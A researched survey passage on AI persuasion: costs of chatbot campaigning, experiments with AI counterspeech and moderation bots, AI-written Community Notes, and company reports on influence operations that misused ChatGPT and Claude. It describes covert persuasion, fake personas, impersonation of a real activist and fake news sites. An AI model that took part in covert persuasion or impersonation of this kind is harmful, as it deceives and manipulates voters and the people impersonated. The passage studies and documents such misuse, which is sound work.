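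Some candidates whose campaigns used AI bots to text voters had mixed feelings about the technology. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his team used it so that voters would feel heard. Campaigns give the bots approved material and instructions for engaging people. Some campaigns mainly want to learn what voters care about, while others also try to change their minds.

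NPR found that some people in the texting industry expected AI to revolutionize political texting, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI wouldn't improve. CBS News reported that early research suggests AI texting can work. The number of conversations is poor evidence either way, because voters who answer a candidate's bot may already like the candidate. To measure the effect, a campaign could text a random part of its list and later compare everyone it texted, including those who ignored the message, with everyone it didn't text.

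### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated whether a campaign would persuade more people by spending the same money on chatbots or on ordinary advertising. They ran two survey experiments and a small trial of ways to recruit people. In the experiments, conversations with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for lower college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

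The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the lasting effect. Reaching a person with a YouTube ad costs about 5 cents, based on the $50 per thousand views that campaign practitioners reported. Conversations are more expensive because people have to choose to take part. The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people typed something to it.

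| Method | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect assumed (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, participants from a survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

(Simon, citing the journal version, gives the top of the chatbot range as $75.)

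The result depends on the third column. The video's effect was also 5 points in the experiment, where people had to watch it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of that effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. With the median, the video's effect would be 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's. They also assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside a survey. If it lost half, its cost would double to between $96 and $148. Both assumptions, which the researchers acknowledge, favour the chatbot, so the figures are better read as a favourable case for chatbots than as a forecast. A "persuaded voter" here means one more person who supports a policy in a survey, not a changed vote.

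Newer models would lower the chatbot's cost. Chen and colleagues later measured a 20-point effect on the tuition question, and if the same proportion of that effect lasted, the cost would fall to between $30 and $50.

Reaching enough voters is a separate problem. The survey site had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to yield about 5,500 persuaded voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing that ad to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 voters. They consider ordinary advertising easier to scale, but a month of YouTube ads reaching 42 million people would persuade only 21,000 under their pessimistic assumption, or about 294,000 using the experts' median.

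### Is attention the limit?

Two months before Tadepalli's November 2026 essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Simon had offered an answer to the question in its title. In his view, persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these limits to hold back good uses as well as bad ones, so a moderator's calming reply would face the same obstacles as a campaign's message.

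The field evidence mostly supports him. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid Meta ad had even a short conversation, and the covert chatbot reached 60% of its users only with help from the home page. The high success rates on r/changemyview, if they are roughly accurate, come from a forum where people had asked for arguments. A chatbot that avoids drawing attention to its arguments also makes them easy to ignore, but attention alone doesn't explain the result of Velez and colleagues, because even the people their chatbot reached changed their views very little.

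Small effects could accumulate over years if they fade slowly enough. Suppose each month of covert remarks adds 0.03 standard deviations. If half of the existing effect survives from month to month, the total never exceeds 0.03 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.06. If nine-tenths survives, the total approaches 0.03 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 after a couple of years, which is nearly the effect of an open conversation. In the social media test, roughly half of the effect had gone after a month. The weekly surveys during the main experiment showed no upward trend, though eight weeks with so few remarks is a weak test of accumulation.

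People may also grow to trust an assistant they have used for years. Participants who trusted the chatbot before the experiment moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be chance. More trust might lead people to raise politics themselves, making covert openings unnecessary. In late September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues. That is a small share of conversations, but the share of people could be larger. If the subject came up at random, someone with 50 conversations a month would have about a 23% chance of discussing an election at least once. The true share of users is probably lower, because politically engaged people, whose views are usually the hardest to change, raise the subject repeatedly.

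Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. But their estimate of 1 percentage point on a hypothetical vote doesn't carry over directly, because their chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought. A company backing one candidate would gain no votes by arguing with that candidate's supporters. If a third of voters use the chatbot and half of those users already support its candidate, a 1-point effect on the remaining users becomes about 0.17 points in the whole electorate, or 1,700 votes in a million. Some elections are closer than that, but the interval around the original estimate includes zero.

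## Experiments with automated replies as moderation

A moderator who replies to an abusive post wants the writer to delete it, or at least to post less abuse afterwards. Researchers can measure both from a platform's records, without a survey. In the experiments below, they found people who had just posted something hateful or insulting, replied to a random subset, and compared what the two groups posted in the following weeks.

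### Replies written by people

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017), Kevin Munger used Twitter accounts he controlled to rebuke white men who had sent other users a racist slur. He varied the accounts' apparent race and number of followers. Only rebukes that seemed to come from a white man with many followers clearly reduced the men's use of the slur.

In a 2021 experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues compared three kinds of reply. Some users received an appeal to empathy, which asked them to think about the people they had attacked. This lowered their xenophobic posting by about 0.1 standard deviations over the next four weeks and made them more likely to delete old posts. Jokes and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

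The human baseline is therefore a small effect that depends on the speaker and the message. In both experiments, the accounts sent prewritten messages that were not tailored to each person's posts. A language model can write a new reply to every post, and many researchers expected this to work better.

### Tailored and stock replies on Twitter/X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel tested that expectation in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024). In June and July 2024, they searched Twitter/X for hateful posts, checked the matches by hand and randomly divided the writers into five groups. One group got no reply. Two got stock messages, one appealing to empathy and the other warning that such posts can damage a person's reputation. For the other two, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) tailored a reply to each post, with one group getting empathetic replies and the other getting warnings.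 The empathy prompt asked for 30 to 40 respectful words explaining why the post was harmful.

The replies came from accounts with unisex English names and a history of harmless posts about things like sunsets. Users learned about the study only afterwards. The table shows what the remaining 2,664 users did over two weeks.

| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
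|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Stock warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the stock warning had a statistically significant benefit. People who received it wrote about one fewer hateful post than people who received no reply, a drop of 11%. The tailored replies had no significant benefit on any measure.

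The evidence that tailoring backfired is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because most of it compares tailored replies with stock ones. Tailored warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than stock warnings, and tailored empathy raised toxicity by 2.8 percentage points more than stock empathy, after adjusting for differences between users. On those measures, neither tailored reply was significantly worse than no reply. People were less likely to delete the post after tailored empathy than after no reply, but stock empathy lowered deletions almost as much, so the appeal to empathy is a more likely cause than the tailoring. The drop was also only from about 38 deletions to 20, with about 530 people in each group.

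Chance could explain some of these results. The experiment compares four kinds of reply with no reply on three measures, which makes twelve comparisons. If none of the replies had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Two comparisons passed, showing a benefit from the stock warning and harm from tailored empathy, but neither would pass a test adjusted for twelve comparisons.

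The results also reverse those of Hangartner and colleagues, who found that empathy worked and warnings didn't. Bär and colleagues suggest that Twitter/X had become more hostile in the meantime. Alternatively, the effects may be so small that each experiment found a different one by chance.

### Private conversations with a chatbot

One public reply from a stranger is a small intervention compared with the nine-minute conversations that changed opinions in survey experiments. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore offered people a private conversation. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit forums, including r/india and r/socialskills, between August 2023 and April 2024. A program found comments that moderators had removed and that Google's Perspective classifier also scored as toxic, then used the forum's official message system to invite the writers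 to talk to a chatbot. The researchers paid none of the 893 people who agreed, and assigned some of them to a control group that did not get the conversation.

The first chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later ones on GPT-4. In the first wave, the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, then explained the problem, told a story or cited the forum's rules. Many people found this condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" For the second wave, the researchers made the tone more casual and had the bots open with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive.

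| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |

The gentler approach produced much better conversations but attracted fewer people. Multiplying the first two rows gives at most about 2 reflective conversations per 100 invitations in the first wave and 3 in the second.

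Some people apologized, asked for advice or described how lonely they were. But over the four weeks after the removed comment, the people who had been offered a conversation behaved no differently from the control group on any measure, including average toxicity, the share of toxic comments, further removals by moderators and, in the second wave, suspensions from Reddit. People who had reflected on their behaviour didn't improve more than people who hadn't.

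This is a demanding test because people in the control group also had a comment removed, received the moderators' invitation and agreed to take part. The experiment therefore measures only what the conversation added. With a few hundred people in each wave, it could also have missed a modest improvement.

Foote and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants may have said what they thought the bot or the researchers wanted to hear. The most toxic users had more hostile conversations, so the good conversations may have been mainly with people who rarely posted abuse and had little to improve. Many participants already knew that their behaviour was wrong, and one enjoyed venting "from the safety of a keyboard". That they already knew may be the most important difference from the survey experiments. A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory changes a belief, but these participants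 needed to act on a belief they already held, when they were angry and the chatbot wasn't there.

### Stock replies to insults

Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, appear to report better results. In their experiment, which ran on Reddit from November 2019 to April 2020, a classifier detected insults and a bot answered with one of 35 messages written by the researchers, not by a language model. The abstract mentions five strategies, but the methods and results list seven: apologizing for the situation, appreciating the discussion (for example, "I love this sub when we stay friendly"), avoiding the argument, proposing a compromise, confronting the writer, smoothing things over and posting a meme.

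People who received a reply were as likely to insult someone in the following week as people who didn't. The control group averaged 1.14 insults that week, and the seven strategy groups all averaged slightly more, between 1.17 and 1.28. These results are much weaker than the abstract's claim that such replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults.

The claim of success depends on people who insulted others often. Hemphill and colleagues fitted a model in which a reply multiplies the expected number of later insults by

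1.064 × 0.987ˣ

where x is the percentage of a person's comments that were insults in the previous month. For someone with x = 0, a reply goes with 6% more insults. The two factors cancel out when x is about 5, and at x = 20 a reply goes with 18% fewer. Even for frequent insulters, however, the share of comments that were insults did not fall. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that these people may have become less active without becoming more civil.

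They recommend appreciation as the best strategy, but it shows the same pattern, with more insults from occasional offenders and fewer from frequent ones. Upvotes weren't a reliable guide to a reply's effect either. Memes earned the most, but frequent insulters who received one went on to post more insults than the model otherwise predicted.

Detection errors may have hidden part of the effect, because telling a harmless commenter to calm down can't reduce that person's insults and may well provoke one. On a test set in which half of the comments were insults, 88% of those the classifier flagged were insults. Insults are rarer on Reddit as a whole, so a larger share of its flags there would be wrong, although a second rule, which required an insulting word aimed at "you", should have removed some of these errors.

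All three experiments followed only the person who had posted the abuse, so they couldn't detect any benefit to the people attacked or to bystanders.

### Why tailoring may fail

Bär and colleagues suspect that people recognized the tailored replies as machine-written and resented the artificial empathy, but they didn't ask users whether they had noticed. The Reddit conversations suggest that machine authorship alone doesn't cause this resentment, because those participants knew from the start that they were talking to a bot and many still spoke openly. People may mind being deceived about the author more than they mind the author being a machine. Researchers could test this by posting the same replies with and without an AI label.

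Condescension has more direct evidence behind it. A stock warning states a rule, while a tailored reply explains to someone why their own words were wrong, which can easily become a lecture. Hostility fell by more than half when Foote and colleagues' bots stopped opening with the removed comment. (The researchers changed the invitation at the same time, so the second wave may also have attracted friendlier people.)

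A detailed public answer also gives an abusive poster attention and something to argue with. One result from Twitter/X fits this idea, though it is one of many subgroup comparisons and could be chance. Tailored empathy was followed by more hateful posts among subscribers to X's paid service, whose posts the platform promotes, than among other users. Foote and colleagues' private conversations had no audience, and people who tried to provoke the bot soon gave up because its replies stayed calm.

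Munger's result suggests that automated replies are also limited by the speaker's standing. A rebuke worked when it came from someone the offender might respect, and *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports a benefit from speakers with far more standing than an unknown account. Although a model can write in any voice, it can't honestly gain standing by doing so.

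Llama 3 and GPT-4 are old, and a current model would probably be better at avoiding stock phrases, following a long thread and noticing irony. But recent models did better in survey experiments largely because they could write more, and an angry stranger won't read 300 words. Foote and colleagues also improved their conversations a great deal between the two waves without any measurable change in behaviour. They propose changing how the intervention is set up as well as its wording, for example by sending follow-up messages or by lifting a ban for people who take part in good faith, which would give them a reason to behave differently.

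### Rephrasing and mediation

A model can also moderate a disagreement by helping people reword their messages instead of rebuking them. In a 2023 experiment, *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans with opposing views on gun control in an online chat. GPT-3 used the conversation so far to suggest rewordings meant to make the other person feel better understood. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The suggestions improved the tone and the reported quality of the conversations and made people more willing to respect their opponents' right to a view, but didn't change opinions about gun control.

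On Mill Road, such a tool might suggest that the angry poster replace "Send them back" with "My children have waited four years and I want to know why". The poster still expresses the grievance and decides what to say, and so has less to resent. But Argyle and colleagues studied volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and someone who wants to hurt people can ignore the suggestion.

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented the "Habermas machine", which writes statements for a whole group and is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Participants first write down their opinions on a question. A language model then drafts possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how far each participant would endorse each draft, much as in best-of-N sampling. Participants criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI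 Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators, where 50% would have been a tie. It adds that the AI's statements took account of dissenting views instead of just siding with the majority.

This is a modest lead, and people who like a statement may not treat their opponents any better afterwards. Critics also object to the goal of agreement. The same paper cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, and a system that optimizes for agreement may smooth over a conflict that people need to have. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which discusses possible uses without repeating the experiment, answers that common ground can include a clear account of where people differ. A statement for Mill Road could say that the group agrees the waiting list is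 too long but disagrees about who should have priority.

Participants' limited attention also constrains mediation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a model can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. People who post abuse in passing seem the least likely to make that effort.

### AI-written Community Notes

The largest current use of language models in moderation corrects posts and leaves their writers alone. On X, volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everybody only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, a program predicts each rating as

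rating = m + u + h + v × s

where m is the average rating, u is the rater's general generosity, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. The remaining term, h, is the note's helpfulness score. Suppose that m is 0.5, u is 0, and two raters have viewpoints of −1 and 1. If they rate a note 1 and 0, a slant of −0.5 explains both ratings and h is 0. If both rate another note 0.9, slant explains nothing and h is 0.4.

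Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, which carry an AI label. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one of these programs. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The program produced 1,614 notes over three months. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts.

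Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The lead was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and less often called them biased. But raters who found fault with a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if the AI had written it (37% against 26%), often because the AI had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim. X showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing, since their program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When they counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores.

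These notes had an AI label and still did well, which is further evidence that people don't reject a text merely because a machine wrote it. A note also has an easier task than counterspeech, because it has to satisfy readers and can succeed even if the person it corrects objects.

X itself now runs the most productive AI writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Two versions of Grok, one trained further on Community Notes data, each write up to three drafts, and a classifier picks the best. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, and another deletes a published proposal if its first few ratings are poor. In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one, so the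 AI seems to be adding corrections as well as replacing human ones.

Both X employees and outside observers describe a takeover by a few writers. Indicator, a news site, worried in May 2026 that power was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that X itself runs the six leading AI writers. X therefore writes about half of the corrections on its own platform, though volunteers still decide which ones appear.

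Notes may change behaviour more than counterspeech does. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which a note raised the odds of the writer deleting the post by 103%. If 10% of writers would have deleted the post anyway, a note would raise that to about 18%. But both studies predate the AI writers, and X doesn't assign notes at random, so posts with notes may differ from others in ways that affect the result.

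The effect on the whole platform is much smaller because most notes arrive late or never. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites findings that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has occurred, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. If reposts follow the same timing, cutting the last fifth of a post's reposts by 46% lowers its total by only about 9%. A note that appeared at the halfway point would lower the total by 23%, so AI writers may help most by making notes appear sooner. Miller and colleagues report that X's system was first 60% of the time on posts where it and another writer both proposed notes.

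So far, even with the extra notes, many politically divisive claims still have no note. A NewsGuard study found that 93.1% of false claims about the US midterms had none (*X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

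## Observed misuse in influence campaigns and public chatbots

Since 2019, researchers have warned about operators who would use language models to pose as invented people and start arguments. AI companies have now published enough cases to compare with those warnings. As predicted, propagandists use models to write more for less money, but most of the campaigns that companies have exposed reached few readers.

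### What researchers expected

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abusive posts. It released larger versions in stages until November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University tested GPT-3 on several propaganda tasks. In one test, people read five short messages against sanctions on China that GPT-3 wrote and the researchers selected, and the share who opposed the sanctions roughly doubled. Buchanan and colleagues expected propagandists to choose from a model's drafts in the same way.

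*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, predicted that cheaper text would attract more propagandists, including firms for hire, and make their work harder to trace. The paper describes a site on which Russian military intelligence used invented journalists. An editor at another publication became suspicious after noticing that the journalists had plagiarized each other. A language model can write a new article each time, leaving no plagiarism to notice.

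The same paper works out when a model saves money. A person who earns w an hour and writes L posts an hour costs w / L per post. With a model, each draft costs c, and a person checks drafts α times as fast as they could write posts. If a share p of the drafts is usable, the model makes each post cheaper when

p > cL / w + 1 / α

Suppose a writer earns $10 an hour and writes ten posts in that time, a model's draft costs one cent, and checking a draft is five times as fast as writing a post. The right-hand side is then 0.01 + 0.2, so the model saves money if more than 21% of its drafts are usable. Current models easily exceed that. However, the formula covers only the cost of writing. If a campaign spends half its budget on accounts, advertising and contacts, even free text would cut its costs by at most half.

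### How companies rate an audience

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published in 2020. In simplified form, its categories are:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without spreading further, or spreads to new communities on one platform.
3. It spreads to new communities on several platforms.
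4. Media outside the social platforms pick it up.
5. Celebrities or politicians repeat it or respond to it.
6. It leads to a change in policy or a call for violence.

The scale measures where a message spreads, which is only loosely related to how many people see it. A post that five million people read on one platform could remain in Category Two. An obscure hoax can reach Category Five if one politician mentions it.

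### Comments with few readers

*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI's first report on such operations as a group, found that the company's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. Nimmo explained in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that a model can help with volume and translation but doesn't solve the main problem, which is distribution.

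*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes operators who prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write English comments by supposed Americans from many backgrounds. The comments blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, and the operators posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories. They also used ChatGPT to edit images, write code and polish reports on their own work. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

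The second campaign attacked US tariffs and technology policy in short comments and cartoons. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion.

OpenAI put this activity in Category One, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement. The company needs data centers, so it has an interest in linking opposition to them with China. But it acknowledged that the public was already concerned about energy prices, and its finding that the campaigns had a negligible audience makes them look less important.

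Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier case in which the model had a larger role. A commercial service promoted different political messages for clients in several countries, using more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political leaning. Claude wrote replies in the appropriate language and also decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts.

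The bot accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Virality may be a poor measure of their influence, because they generally promoted moderate views and aimed for long-term contact. The number of accounts they engaged with isn't a good measure either, because a bot can engage with someone who never notices it. Anthropic found the messages consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but couldn't confirm that a state was behind them.

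### Nine operations on Claude

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen larger operations. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence cases, which the table lists with the company's own ratings.

| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio operation, Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts, criteria for judging journalists | 4 |
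| Three Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Headlines, invented stories, image prompts | 3 |
| Campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates | Reports, ghost-written UN testimony, profiles of politicians | 3 |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Election platform for Malaysia, run from Istanbul | Software for some 1,000 fake accounts, false dossiers | 2 |
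| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, invented spokespeople | 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | not rated |

The French agency's high output achieved little by itself. Its sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Claude rewrote real news with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake commenters promoted the articles on X, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement from real people.

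The radio operation had an audience from the start because a local station broadcast its material daily. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, supplied talking points, and Claude turned them into that material. Claude also helped run the newsroom by drafting contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and by writing criteria for judging journalists' articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude which journalists to keep and which to dismiss. The Russian state-media workers also had editors, websites and airtime before they began using a model. Anthropic found that operations that used state media had the widest genuine reach.

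In the Bangladeshi case, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Such cases support the forecast that models would let small groups do the work of large ones. The forecast about firms for hire has also come true, because the French, Turkish and earlier multi-client operations were all commercial.

Most of these operators steered Claude with ordinary text. The operator working for the Emirates kept a standing file of aims and instructions that guided hundreds of sessions, much as a system prompt would. The Kenyan operator supplied the opinions and hashtags and mainly wanted Claude to make each batch sound spontaneous. This operator also used the same method to advertise shops.

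In the operation most similar to the persuasive conversations in survey experiments, the operators impersonated a real Iranian activist. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know he was being impersonated. Munger's experiment on Twitter suggested that a message works better when it comes from someone the reader might respect, and these operators used the activist's standing with his contacts. Nobody measured whether the contacts changed their minds.

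A company's own account of the effects can be uncertain. Anthropic's overview of the nine cases refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its detailed account of the Emirati case says only that two people were meant to deliver the testimony. Anthropic adds that it can't confirm whether any of it reached its audience.

### Articles and hoaxes in real publications

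*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, describes two cases in which operators got material into established media. OpenAI named the Iranian case "Bogus Bylines" and the Russian case "Dark Clark".

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors from seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles from July 2025 onwards, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian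 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

This comparison is useful because the same group used the same chatbot and the main difference was the route to readers, although articles and comments also differ in length and quality. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, argued in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the model not only saved time but also helped the operators write English that read as authentic, which he thinks an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. But some of the articles didn't go through an editor, such as those one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, where anyone can publish without prior review.

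The Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors. It ran a fake research centre that supposedly studied Indian communities in Latin America, under an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre recruited real researchers, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and produced much of its published material. The operators also used ChatGPT to write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, a few of which spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

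Its most successful hoax began in Peru. By the group's own account, it sent schools an email in the name of an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event at a school. A Polish site then covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland.

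OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it has given. But AI may have contributed little to the hoax, since the known steps were an impersonation by email, a local controversy and two news reports. The operators' reports are also unreliable, because the operators had good reason to exaggerate to their superiors and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

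OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Operators can also borrow credibility by claiming ties to real experts. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian group that had used ChatGPT to promote a supposed institute in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* found that the institute listed as affiliates at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

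### The GoLaxy documents

Other evidence comes from the leaked internal documents of an operator, GoLaxy, instead of from the company whose model it used. GoLaxy is a Beijing firm that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson found 399 pages of the documents, which The New York Times first reported in August 2025. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, later analysed them.

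The documents describe a product called the GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System, which spreads content across social media, and the data the firm had gathered for targeting. According to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), that data covers more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people, at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. This is much closer to the automated, personalized propaganda that had been forecast than a batch of comments about electricity prices is.

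The GoLaxy documents are stronger evidence of intentions than of results. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived, Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) reports that GoLaxy apparently ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the company denied providing technical support for activities there. Known deployments seemed to be limited to the Indo-Pacific, so the American profiles suggest preparation for a campaign but don't show that one took place. Defense One (2025) reports that nobody has publicly confirmed that the Chinese government directly controls GoLaxy, although the documents indicate that it has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

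GoLaxy sells propaganda, so it has the same reason to exaggerate as the Russian operators writing to their superiors. The survey experiments on personalization also suggest that detailed profiles would improve political persuasion less than GoLaxy's customers might hope. But profiles have other uses, such as choosing whom to monitor or intimidate.

### What the companies cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic can each see only how people use that company's models. Operators who download an open model leave no records with either company, and OpenAI has noted that one Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasizes open models. Other operators switch between services. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI shared a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different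 stages of their work.

Uneven detection can distort the public record. Suppose that 100 operations run in a year, half on company chatbots and half on private copies of open models. If companies catch half of the first group and outside researchers catch a tenth of the second, the public record will contain 25 operations on company chatbots and 5 on open models. A reader would wrongly conclude that propagandists avoid open models.

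Outside researchers can sometimes identify machine-written propaganda without a company's records. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined documents from one campaign and found suspiciously repetitive wording and leaked prompts, which are instructions to the model left in the text. Such clues mostly expose careless operators. Someone who edits each text and runs a private model could avoid detection through either company records or clues in the text, so the known cases may be less skilful than average.

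The record could also understate what the known operations would have achieved. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still building it, and says it banned several before they could find an audience. Their low ratings partly reflect those bans. Once content leaves Claude, the company relies on public posts and other platforms' data to track it.

None of the ratings measures persuasion. In the propaganda experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, an article by GPT-3 raised agreement with a claim by about 19 percentage points among people who had to read it. If one person in a hundred in the target population reads such an article, and it affects them as much, average agreement rises by about 0.2 points. The outlet's 2 million followers can't be treated as readers because nobody has published how many of them opened an Iranian article. Campaigns may also have aims that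 don't require persuading anyone, such as harassing a dissident or impressing a client.

### One propaganda site before and after

Morgan Wack and colleagues came closer to isolating what a model adds in *Generative Propaganda* (2025). They studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site largely copied articles from other publications until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. After the change, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans who read articles from both periods found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

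The model therefore seems to have increased output without reducing quality, as the cost formula predicts. However, the study had no comparison site that kept its old methods, and the Gaza war, which began within weeks of the switch, could by itself have increased the amount and variety of news. The survey also doesn't show how many people read the site.

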